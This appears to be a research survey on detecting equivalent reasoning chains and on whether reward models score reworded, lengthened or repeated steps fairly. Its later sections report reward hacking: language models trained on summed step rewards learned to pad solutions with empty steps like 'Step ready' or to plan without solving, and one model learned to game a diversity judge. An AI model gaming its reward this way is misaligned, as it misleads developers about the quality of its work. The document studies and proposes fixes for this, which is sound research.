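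### Language models and people as judges

A language-model judge groups solutions according to a given definition of sameness. It can apply coarser standards than a step classifier, including sameness of strategy. Its errors depend heavily on the instructions. The amplitude pair is typical of the false merges that GPT-4o made at first. With simple instructions, Lee and colleagues' judge made the opposite error, separating solutions with the same idea because, for example, one added a check at the end. Their final instructions list differences to ignore and tell the judge to merge when in doubt.

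One study defines two approaches as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or view it differently (for example, through coordinates rather than pure geometry). To test this definition, the researchers had two people label each of 80 pairs of correct solutions. The annotators agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 85 per cent of pairs.

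The judge made most of its errors on pairs that the human annotators disagreed about. It differed from the human label on only 2 of the 64 pairs they agreed on, which leaves about 10 errors among the 16 disputed pairs. The annotators agreed on 91 per cent of pairs in intermediate algebra but only 67 per cent in geometry and in counting and probability. Since half the pairs had the same approach by design, random labelling would give about 50 per cent agreement.

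Other studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted solutions to competition problems into strategies they defined separately for each problem. Kappa was 0.87 between pairs of human coders, 0.81 between two language models, and 0.79 between human and model labels. The last figure comes only from solutions on which the two models had agreed, so it probably overstates the models' reliability on the full set.

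The categories can be questioned even when agreement is high. One of the problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One solution splits into cases by the color of the unused cube and gets 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Another starts with all 3⁸ colorings and subtracts those that use too many cubes of some color. The coding scheme assigns both to the same strategy because both divide the problem by color. Someone interested in which mistakes the solutions could share might separate them.

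Agreement was much lower in *Learning How to Cube* (2026), where two experts sorted 50 reasoning traces by their main heuristic, such as how often a variable occurs. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.37, and a language model's kappas with them were 0.45 and 0.48. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but the experts disagreed too much for their labels to be a clear standard for judging its groupings. Agreement may have been higher in *Beyond Accuracy* because it gave its AI coders a list of strategies specific to each problem, whereas the heuristics in *Learning How to Cube* were general categories.

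### Symbolic tools

A computer algebra system can compare two formulas by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result simplifies to zero. This identifies (x − 2)(x − 3) and x² − 5x + 6 as equal. It may also treat (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 as equal, though the first is undefined at x = 1. If x is a length, √(x²) and x are the same, but the system will treat them as different unless someone specifies that x is not negative.

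A constraint solver can compare statements as well as expressions. It searches for values that make one statement true and the other false, and if it proves there are none, the statements are equivalent. It counts "2x = 6" and "x + 1 = 4" as equivalent, although they may come from quite different calculations. False splits, where equivalent statements are judged different, often come from the translation into the solver's language. "More than 2 people" and "at least 3 people" are equivalent, but the solver will find a counterexample at 2.5 if the translation allows fractions.

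Formal proof languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every inference, do not provide a reliable way to compare whole arguments. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so its equality test would merge a solution by factoring with one by the quadratic formula. Comparing the stored proofs symbol by symbol would instead split two proofs that cite interchangeable lemmas under different names. Flawed chains, such as the one with the sign error, have no valid formal proof, so this method cannot group them with other copies of the same mistake.

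All these tools need exact input, which reasoning chains seldom provide. Liu and colleagues tried a simple version on GSM8K, where their Qwen model often marks its formulas consistently. They extracted the formulas and merged steps that had identical ones. This cut tokens by 26 per cent with no change in accuracy, while EquivPruner cut them by 48 per cent. Exact matching treats 3 × 4 = 12 and 4 × 3 = 12 as different steps, and it merges two steps that calculate 3 × 4 for different quantities.

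Symbolic comparison works best for final answers. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026), for example, groups answers by their normalised text and numerical value.

### From similar pairs to groups

Most of these methods compare two texts at a time, but counting distinct arguments requires sorting the texts into groups. As *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) explains, pairwise decisions divide texts into separate groups if the relation is symmetric and transitive. Similarity above a threshold need not be transitive. Suppose an encoder gives three chains vectors at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but the outer two have only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the middle chain matches both outer chains, but the outer chains do not match each other.

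Three correct solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 could produce this pattern:

- Chain A completes the square, which gives (x − 5/2)² = 1/4.
- Chain B completes the square for the general equation ax² + bx + c = 0, obtains the quadratic formula and substitutes the numbers.
- Chain C quotes the quadratic formula and substitutes the numbers.

A judge could reasonably match A with B, because both complete the square, and B with C, because both substitute into the formula. A and C share little except the answer.

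If a language model matches chain A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the number of groups depends on the rule for forming them. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) recognises that a language model's judgments may not be transitive and puts all chains connected by a series of matches into one group, which merges A with C. Kuhn and colleagues' program compares each new text only with the first member of each group. If the chains arrive in the order A, B, C, it groups A with B and leaves C separate. If B arrives first, it puts all three in one group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters but found that it caused no noticeable problem for short answers. Requiring every pair in a group to match would keep A and C apart, but the program would still need a rule for whether B goes with A or with C.

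Grouping chains by linking matched pairs becomes riskier as samples grow, because a single false match between two groups merges them. The running example has four correct formula chains and three with the sign error, which makes 12 pairs across the two groups. If a method wrongly matches only 5 per cent of such pairs, and its errors are independent, the chance that it merges the groups is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent.

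### Which mistakes cost more

In a search, false merges are usually worse than missed ones, because they may delete the only branch that leads to the answer. Liu and colleagues' comparison of pruning methods on MATH is consistent with this. With Mistral-7B, a pruner based on a general-purpose sentence encoder cut tokens by 37 per cent, more than EquivPruner did, but accuracy fell from 36.6 to 33.0 per cent, or 18 problems out of 500. Edit distance with a strict threshold of 0.95 merged too little. With the 7B Qwen model, it saved only 1.5 per cent of tokens, and accuracy changed by two problems.

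Either a false merge or a false split can change which answer wins a vote. Under the rule that adds up class averages, the right answer won the running example by 1.6 to 0.8. If the program falsely merges factoring with the correct formula, the right answer has only one class, with an average of 0.74, and loses by 0.8 to 0.74. If the program instead splits the sign-error chains into two classes that each average 0.8, the vote is tied at 1.6. With three such classes, the wrong answer wins by 2.4 to 1.6.

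False splits are especially damaging to estimates of how many distinct arguments a model can produce. One estimate that McCabe and colleagues discuss multiplies the number of observed classes by n/(n − f), where n is the sample size and f is the number of classes seen only once. The eight chains contain three classes, one of them seen once, which gives 3 × 8/7, or about 3.4. If the program wrongly puts one correct formula chain in a class of its own, the estimate rises to 4 × 8/6, or about 5.3.

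When training rewards variety, a judge that mistakes a reworded solution for a new one causes the language model to be rewarded for rewording. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on one judge's groupings learned to produce differences that this judge counted but an independent judge did not. The agreement figures for judges were measured on solutions that no model had written to influence them, so they may not hold once a model is trained against the judge.

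## Do reward models score equivalent chains equally?

A PRM r should satisfy r(x) = r(x′), where x is a problem followed by the first few steps of a chain, and x′ is the same problem followed by rewordings of those steps. If two chains contain independent steps in a different order, their scores need to match only once both chains include the same steps.

The requirement is less strict for scores that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call such a scorer a value model and distinguish it from a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct. Rewording a correct step cannot make it wrong, but it can change what a language model writes next. If spelling out −b = −(−5) = 5 makes a later sign error less likely, a value model should give the longer wording a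 higher score. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers who train PRMs on success rates are in effect building value models, even if they use the scores to judge correctness.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that inputs with the same meaning should get similar scores, but it mainly tests the weaker requirement that a reward model still rank two responses in the same order after the same change to both. It does this because few changes are perfectly neutral. For example, putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but might justify a lower score for style. If both responses have them, the order should stay the same.

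A scorer can pass this test and still score equivalent chains unequally. Suppose it gives a correct chain 0.80 and a flawed one 0.75, and adds 0.10 to any chain with wordy steps. If both chains become wordy, the correct one still wins, 0.90 to 0.85. But if the sample contains the concise correct chain and a wordy version of the flawed one, best-of-N picks the flawed chain, 0.85 to 0.80. A stable ranking is therefore not enough for best-of-N, which needs equivalent chains to get equal or nearly equal scores.

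### Longer wording

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested PRMs on steps they had lengthened in two ways without changing the reasoning. The first way was to repeat a step's text within the step. In a problem about the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), for example, the lengthened step calculates r = √(0² + 3²) = 3 twice. The second was to have the language model DeepSeek rewrite each step at greater length, with instructions to keep the meaning, the number of steps and any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 rewrites, 95.3 per cent passed.

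The same PRM consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. Zheng and colleagues plot the score distributions for the rewrites, some of which may explain a step better than the original did. Verbatim repeats are a cleaner test because they add no new explanation. Both methods keep the number of steps fixed, so the effect is separate from any reward a chain gains by adding steps.

To correct the scores, Zheng and colleagues train a second, smaller network to estimate how much of a score comes from verbosity. If r is the PRM's score, b is this network's output (between 0 and 1) and ℓ is the number of tokens in the step, the corrected score is

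b × (r − c) − α × ℓ,

where c and α are constants that control the strength of the correction. Training penalises correlation between r and step length and rewards correlation between b and step length. Random changes to the smaller network's input make the text hard to interpret, so that the network learns about length rather than meaning. A further term fits the product r × b to the correctness labels, which prevents the PRM from ignoring correctness.

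In an example with invented scores, a 50-token step has r = 0.90 and b = 0.3, and its 100-token version has r = 0.95 and b = 0.6. With c = 1.1 and α = 0.0001, settings that worked well in the experiments, the corrected scores are 0.3 × (−0.20) − 0.005 = −0.065 for the short version and 0.6 × (−0.15) − 0.010 = −0.100 for the long one. The long version now scores lower, but the scores still differ because the formula doesn't force them to match. Zheng and colleagues found that c = 0.7 worked best on solutions by one of their models, MetaMath-Mistral-7B. With that value, the scores in the example become 0.055 and 0.140, so the correction widens the gap in favor of the long version. Whenever r is above c, a larger b raises the score.

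The correction brought the score distributions of the original and lengthened steps much closer together. Zheng and colleagues also measured its effect on best-of-16 selection, with eight original and eight lengthened solutions per problem. They scored each chain by its lowest step score. The table shows results before and after the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM-Plus, a set of school math problems. The length is the average for the chosen solutions over both benchmarks.

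| Model that wrote the solutions | Accuracy on MATH500 | Accuracy on GSM-Plus | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% → 49.2% | 71.0% → 73.8% | 440 → 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0% → 37.2% | 59.5% → 61.4% | 445 → 308 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4% → 31.4% | 59.1% → 60.3% | 350 → 276 |

The chosen solutions became much shorter in every row, but only the Llama solutions gained much accuracy on MATH500, with 22 more problems correct, compared with one and five more for the other two. The uncorrected PRM's bias toward length therefore seems to have done limited harm in these tests, probably because a long version of a correct solution is still correct. The bias does harm when extra length makes a wrong solution score higher than a correct one.

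A simple length penalty does not solve the problem. On its own, it raised average accuracy on the Llama solutions only from 57.9 to 58.2 per cent. Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.1 in the full method cut accuracy on MATH500 from 49.2 to 38.8 per cent. A scorer that strongly favors short steps also treats equivalent steps unequally, and it may reject solutions that need longer ones.

### A change of answer format

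Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models from late 2024 on transformed versions of RewardBench, a standard test in which each item contains a better and a worse response to the same prompt. They applied 28 transformations. Some use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks, while others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, or target a particular subject. The models score whole responses, so the results apply more directly to ORMs than to PRMs.

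The paraphrases did not cover math, where the clearest evidence comes from a transformation called Swap Format. In every math item in RewardBench, the better solution has its final answer in a box and the worse one has it under the heading "# Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning. Nine of the ten models then picked the better solution less often, and accuracy across all ten fell by an average of about 10 percentage points. One 8-billion-parameter model fell from 95 to 73 per cent and a 27-billion-parameter model fell from 91 to 71 per cent, while a 20-billion-parameter model rose from 94 to 95 per cent.

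Individual scores changed too. The better solution generally lost points when its answer was no longer boxed, and the worse solution generally gained points when its answer was boxed, so the models were giving different scores to the same reasoning. The test is harsh because the swap makes the format point to the wrong solution instead of merely removing the clue. The models were much less sensitive to added spaces around punctuation, which Wu and colleagues tested on everything except programs and which lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points.

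To make a reward model more consistent, Wu and colleagues trained it on responses to general prompts and on paraphrases of those responses. For a response y with a paraphrase y′ and a human score s, the training loss is

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))².

The first term pulls the score towards the human score s, and the second pulls the two scores towards each other. Wu and colleagues set α to 10. They also tried adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the same human score, which pulls both scores towards s but does not compare them. The table gives accuracy on the reasoning category of the benchmark.

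| Training | Original items | Transformed items | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| Penalty for unequal scores | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The penalty removed about a quarter of the drop, even though the training data did not specifically cover math or programming. It also lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 points, though some of that accuracy may have come from clues such as the box. The category includes both math and programming, and some of the programming transformations are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to each line of correct code. The improvement for reworded math solutions alone could therefore be larger or smaller.

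### A preference for similar patterns

Chen, Wang and colleagues report in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that PRMs tend to select responses with similar underlying patterns. The experiment compared solutions to math problems with solutions to programming problems, and none of the pairs were equivalent chains, so the result is not evidence that PRMs favor copies.

The measure uses a reference language model. For each response, Chen and colleagues multiply every weight in the model by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight. The gradient shows how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the output. The absolute values of these products form a vector, and responses count as more similar when their vectors point more closely in the same direction. Chen and colleagues applied the measure to responses from one language model, before and after selection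 by a PRM.

| Math responses | Programming responses | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 26.75 |
| Selected by the math PRM | All | 29.07 |
| All | Selected by the programming PRM | 29.42 |
| Selected by the math PRM | Selected by the programming PRM | 30.95 |

Selection made the two sets more alike. Chen and colleagues suggest that the PRMs respond to patterns the two subjects share, citing the higher scores of responses that stop to rethink. But correct responses may resemble each other more than incorrect ones do, in which case any good selector would raise the similarity. Comparing the selected responses with equally accurate ones picked at random would help separate these explanations. Neither explanation implies that a PRM gives a chain more credit because the sample contains other chains like it.

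### Noise in the step labels

Equivalent steps can also get different labels in a PRM's training data. To label steps automatically, Zhang and colleagues had a language model complete each partial solution eight times. They tried soft labels, which are the share of completions that reach the right answer, and hard labels, which mark a step correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

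Suppose two equivalent partial solutions each have a true success rate of 0.5, and each gets a soft label equal to its share of successes in eight tries. The number of successes has a variance of 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2, so the share has a variance of 2/64, or about 0.031. The difference between two independent shares has twice that variance, 0.0625, which gives a standard deviation of 0.25. One wording could easily get the label 0.375 and the other 0.625. The two labels are identical only about 20 per cent of the time.

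Hard labels are more stable in this case, because all eight completions fail only 1 time in 256. They are much less stable for partial solutions that rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 0.1, all eight completions fail 43 per cent of the time, and two equivalent partial solutions get different hard labels about 49 per cent of the time.

This noise does not systematically favor any particular wording. If a network responds to two wordings in the same way, training on soft labels moves both scores towards the average of their labels, and much of the noise cancels out over many examples. Scores remain unequal where the network has learned the noise in the labels for particular wordings. Averaging does not remove a bias towards long steps, because that bias has a consistent direction.

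Developers could reduce the noise by pooling completions from equivalent partial solutions. In the example, both wordings would get the same label, based on 16 completions, with a standard deviation of 0.125. But this depends on detecting equivalence correctly. A program that merged a correct use of the quadratic formula with the sign error would give both the same label.

More completions do not help if the model that writes them makes systematic mistakes, such as reaching right answers from wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues compared labels from completions with labels from a language-model judge on the same 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first wrong step, the PRM trained on completion labels had an average F1 score of 40.1, and the one trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5. A PRM trained on about 264,000 solutions with human labels scored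 56.5. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the two kinds of label agreed on where the error was, about 40 per cent of the data. A PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. However, this filter does not compare equivalent solutions, so it may keep one wording and discard another.

A newer approach trains a PRM to predict how reliable its own score is. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the PRM predicts a success rate μ and a concentration κ, which together define a beta distribution over plausible success rates between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so for μ = 0.5 it is 0.25 when κ is 3 and 0.10 when κ is 24. Training maximises the probability of the observed number of successes under this distribution, and a further term penalises high concentration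 when μ is far from the observed share of successes.

Li and colleagues present this as an improvement on fitting the observed share as if it were exact. But the usual cross-entropy loss already matches the likelihood of the counts, up to a constant factor, when the success rate is a single number and every partial solution has the same number of completions. The main addition is therefore κ, which lets the PRM represent uncertainty about the success rate.

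With 16 completions for each partial solution, the method improved best-of-16 accuracy on visual reasoning benchmarks by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM, depending on the base model. The selection rule averages the step scores and subtracts a penalty for steps with a high standard deviation. The penalty can keep a chain from being selected because a few uncertain scores happened to be high. It does not make equivalent steps score the same, and since the network predicts κ from the same text, rewording a step could change κ as well.

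Li and colleagues also use the reliability estimate to decide when to stop sampling. The program stops when a pessimistic score for the best candidate is higher than an optimistic score for every other candidate. This rule fails when the sample contains a rewording of the best candidate with the same score and some uncertainty, because the copy's optimistic score is always higher than the original's pessimistic one. The program then keeps sampling, although choosing between the two would not change the answer.

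### Near-copies in preference data

Copies in the training data can distort a reward model even if all their labels are accurate. In the earlier preference data example, adding two near-copies of answer C moved B above A, although nobody's opinion of A or B had changed. Procaccia and colleagues, who study preference data, call two answers approximate clones if they are close under some measure of distance and every annotator values them about equally. For text, this might be the distance between their embeddings.

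They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of an existing answer has an arbitrarily small effect on the learned rewards. For any dataset of answers and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one changes the reward of every existing answer by at most δ. The rewards of the new answer and the one it resembles must also differ by at most δ.

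The standard method does not have this property. It assumes that each answer x has a single reward r(x) and that people prefer x to y with probability

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

It then finds the rewards that best fit the observed choices, with a penalty on large rewards. In the example, people prefer A to B in 60 per cent of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B to C in 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1). Under the model, the odds of preferring A to C should be 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1, or about 93 per cent. People actually prefer A to C in 80 per cent of comparisons, so no set of rewards fits all three results.

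Such conflicts can arise when annotators want different things. The fitted rewards are then a compromise between the comparisons, and three near-copies of C give comparisons with C three times as much influence. If all annotators had the same rewards and chose according to the model, one set of rewards would fit every comparison, and copies would have little effect except through the penalty.

In Procaccia and colleagues' equation for the compromise, each answer's average win rate in the data equals the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict, plus the answer's reward times a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. Both averages count every answer in the dataset once, with each copy counted separately.

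Their alternative weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. The training loss counts each comparison in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights, and it also weights the penalty on each reward. For example, suppose the possible answers fill a 1-by-1 square, and the dataset contains answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Someone then adds a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1).

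| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The original at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375 alone and a combined weight of 0.420 with its near-copy. If every answer counted equally, their share would have risen from a third to a half. The copy takes most of their combined weight, but this matters little because people value the two about equally. As the copy moves closer to the original, their combined weight approaches 0.375.

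In the example with A, B and C, suppose each answer starts with a weight of one third and the near-copies share C's third. A's weighted win rate is then (0.6 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.47, and B's is (0.4 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.43. These figures are the same with or without the copies, so A stays first.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards change gradually with distance, every pair of answers is compared, and there is enough data for the observed preferences to match the population's. The weights depend on the chosen distance measure and space of possible answers. Robustness does not guarantee accuracy, because even with only two kinds of annotator and two answers, no method can always recover the population's average rewards from the annotators' comparisons.

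Procaccia and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions in a case study. They used descriptions of Paris written by a language model, with simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Each description appeared in only one comparison. With the standard method, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted method, the average rewards stayed roughly the same. They built the case study to show the problem and do not claim to know how often it occurs in real data.

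The theory concerns preference data in general, not reasoning steps, and its assumption of gradual change fits mathematics poorly. Under a distance based on wording, the correct formula step and the sign error would count as clones, and both would be given less weight.

PRMs also usually learn from labels on individual steps instead of comparisons. A network flexible enough to fit each step separately would learn that step's average label, however many copies of other steps the data contained. Real networks use the same weights for all steps, so an argument that appears often in the data can still influence the scores of other steps. The theorem about comparisons does not show how large this effect is for a PRM.

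### Training on ties

Equivalent chains can also be used to correct a reward model, by telling it that they are equally good. Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses to ordinary preference data and either chooses the winner of each pair at random or includes the pair twice, once with each response as the winner. If m is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a pair that appears both ways is

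log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m).

The loss is lowest when m is zero, at about 1.39, and rises to about 2.25 at m = 2. For small differences, it is close to 1.39 + m²/4, so it acts almost exactly like Wu and colleagues' squared penalty for unequal scores. Tie training has the practical advantage of needing no change to the loss function.

In the theorem behind tie training, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Some features, such as correctness, determine how good a response is, while others, such as length, only tend to accompany good responses. If training changes the weights only slightly, ordinary preference training generally leaves some weight on these accompanying features, even with unlimited data and accurate preferences. Under a further stability assumption, adding ties reduces the weight on any such feature that differs within the tied pairs. The reduction grows with the proportion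 of ties and doesn't require identifying the feature first.

Rewordings of a correct chain are a natural source of ties because they are equally correct but differ in length, format and phrasing. The supporting experiments used linear models, a small neural network and a small language model that recommended hotels, so they do not show how well training on ties works for reasoning. Mistaken ties would also harm the reward model. For example, if a program labeled the correct formula chain and the sign-error chain as a tie, training would teach the model to ignore the sign.

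In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) create ties without judging whether answers are equivalent. They take two answers to one question, pair them with an unrelated question and label them as tied, since neither answers the new question. They combine these ties with pairs in which a language model has made an answer better or worse in one important respect, such as accuracy. Together, these pairs improved results on the reasoning part of RewardBench by up to 7.2 per cent and made the reward model more robust on *reWordBench*. But ties on unrelated questions do not directly teach a reward model that two wordings of a solution deserve the same score on the original question.

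### Unequal scores or too much weight

Unequal scoring and overweighting by number are different faults that require different experiments to detect. To test for unequal scoring, an experimenter changes the form of a chain and keeps the number of copies fixed. *CoLD* did this for PRMs by making steps longer, the Swap Format test did it for models that score whole solutions, and both found unequal scores. Label noise may also cause unequal scoring, but the calculation above shows only that training labels can differ, not that a finished PRM's scores do.

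An experimenter can detect overweighting by number by adding copies while keeping everyone's opinions fixed. Procaccia and colleagues did this with preference data, not reasoning steps, and found that the copies changed the learned rewards. The similarity scores in Chen and colleagues' study are not evidence of either fault.

Correcting one fault can leave the other in place. In the running example, the scorer scored all six wordings of the sign error alike, and they still won the weighted vote. A rule that allowed only one chain from each equivalence class into the vote would remove the extra weight. But if the rule kept the highest-scoring wording, it would still favor an argument for having a version that happened to score well.

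## Can a chain raise its reward by repeating steps?

Repeating a good step can raise a chain's average score while leaving its minimum unchanged. The effect differs under other aggregation rules.

Suppose a chain has five steps that each score 0.9, and the model adds five restatements that also score 0.9. A second chain has four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.3, and the model adds five restatements of the 0.9 steps.

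| Aggregation rule | Five good steps | With restatements | Four good steps and a weak one | With restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

An extra step raises the sum of the step scores whenever its own score is above zero. It raises the mean only if it scores above the current mean, so a chain with a low-scoring step can raise its mean by repeating a high-scoring one. Eight restatements would lift the second chain's mean above that of a chain whose steps all score 0.85. An extra step can never raise the minimum, and it can't raise the product if scores lie between 0 and 1.

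Multiplying step scores therefore discourages repetition, but it also penalises steps that a proof needs. Ten necessary steps scored 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, which is lower than the 0.37 for five steps scored 0.82 each. The geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n scores, removes this penalty but again lets padding offset a weak step's low score.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much the product's dependence on the number of steps affects selection. Starting with 32 solutions to each problem, the test deletes a step from one solution, rescores the shortened version and substitutes it for another candidate in the pool. For all seven scorers on both benchmarks, the deletion changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The difference was only 1 to 2 points for one widely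 used PRM from the Qwen family.

With that PRM and no deletions, the two rules selected different solutions to 216 of 500 MATH problems, but the solutions selected by the product were correct on 372 problems and those selected by the geometric mean on 369. So the choice of rule often changes which chain is selected, but seldom whether its answer is right. This is only indirect evidence about repetition, because the test removes steps instead of adding them.

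### What happens when a model trains on the sum

Padding is mostly accidental when a developer chooses among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to pad, because training makes high-reward text more probable. The algorithm also usually maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards, and summing is the rule most open to padding.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on math problems with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which makes text more probable when its return is higher than a second network predicted. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step also earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1.

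The number of steps rose sharply, and accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9 to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data. In one solution, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just a word or an emoji, such as "Step ready", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The PRM rated these steps as poor, but their scores were still positive, and the return reached 146. At 0.13 per step, 39 meaningless steps earn more than a correct answer.

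Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by padding a solution to a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done.", copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. Adding nonsense steps or copies of a middle step raised the summed reward far above that of the original solution.

Two common remedies also failed. When a penalty was subtracted for each step, padded versions still scored higher than the original. Dividing the rewards by the number of steps, which turns the sum into a mean, still favored the version that repeated its last sentence if it had enough copies.

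### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit what a chain can earn from its steps. Clip replaces the score r of each step with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. If η is 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns nothing, one that scores 0.3 earns −0.5 and "Step ready" at 0.12 earns −0.68. No chain can earn more than zero from its steps, so padding cannot raise the total. But a restatement that scores 0.9 costs nothing, so Clip penalises nonsense without penalising repetition of good steps.

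Delta gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one. For a chain of K steps with scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the rewards are

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for each step k before the second-to-last,
- rₖ for the second-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, which depends only on whether the answer is correct.

The total telescopes, which means that neighbouring terms cancel:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁.

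However many restatements follow the first step, the chain earns r₁ from the PRM, which is at most 1.

PPO can still distinguish good later steps from bad ones because it credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward. For step k, those rewards add up to rₖ, the step's own score.

Bounding the total still leaves a small incentive to repeat steps. Suppose a model is ready to write its last step and will get the answer right. PPO credits that last step with 5 points. If the model writes a restatement first, PPO credits the restatement with 5.9. The chain's total does not rise, because the reward of the step before the restatement falls by 0.9, but PPO does not subtract that loss from the restatement's credit. Training with Delta was nevertheless stable in the experiments.

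Delta closely resembles potential-based reward shaping, an older technique for adding intermediate rewards without changing which behavior is best. Shaping assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every partial solution. A step from partial solution p to p′ earns Φ(p′) − Φ(p). These rewards also telescope, so their total is the final potential minus the initial one. If every finished solution has a potential of zero, this total is the same for all chains, so shaping cannot give a padded chain an advantage over a concise one.

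If Φ is the negative of the PRM's score, shaping produces the same differences as Delta but assigns each one to the later of the two steps. The total shaping reward from a step onward then depends only on the partial solution before that step, which the step cannot change. Under Delta, the total depends on the partial solution that includes the step. Delta can therefore teach a model to prefer steps with high scores, but it lacks shaping's guarantee that the best behavior stays the same.

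The table shows accuracy on MATH after training, first when the model always picks the most probable next token and then when it samples at random. The figures for summed PRM scores come from the first of five passes through the data, because performance got worse after that.

| Reward | Most probable tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
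| Correct answer + summed PRM scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta removed the damage, but training with the PRM was then little better than training with the reward for correct answers alone. Across six models, adding the PRM with both methods raised greedy decoding accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and it lowered accuracy for one model.

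Padding can be rewarded even when training only subtracts points for mistakes. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to list the wrong steps in each solution, then lowered the reward of the tokens in those steps. When this penalty was too large, solutions grew longer and the reward per token rose, but accuracy fell. The model being trained had learned to write long series of simple, correct steps. Xie and colleagues responded by giving the final answer more weight than the penalty.

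### Training on the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that developers often select solutions by their lowest step score but train on the sum. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. If step w has the lowest score in a chain of n steps, the return for step t is

- min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w,
- 0 if t > w.

Training thus holds the worst step and those that led to it responsible for the low score, and gives later steps no credit from the PRM. To fit this into existing software, which adds up rewards, Cheng and colleagues replace each score rᵢ with

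rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T).

The fraction gives low scores most of the weight, and a smaller T brings the weighted sum closer to the true minimum. The paper uses T = 0.1. The weighted sum is then 0.9 for five steps that each score 0.9, and it is the same for ten. For the chain with a weak step at 0.3, the sum is 0.306, and adding five restatements raises it only to 0.313. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 200 restatements.

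Cheng and colleagues compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the sum, training collapsed at about step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five math benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to around 30. Reasoning steps that discussed how to approach the problem scored higher than flawed attempts to solve it, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. The collapse came from this rather than from literal repetition.

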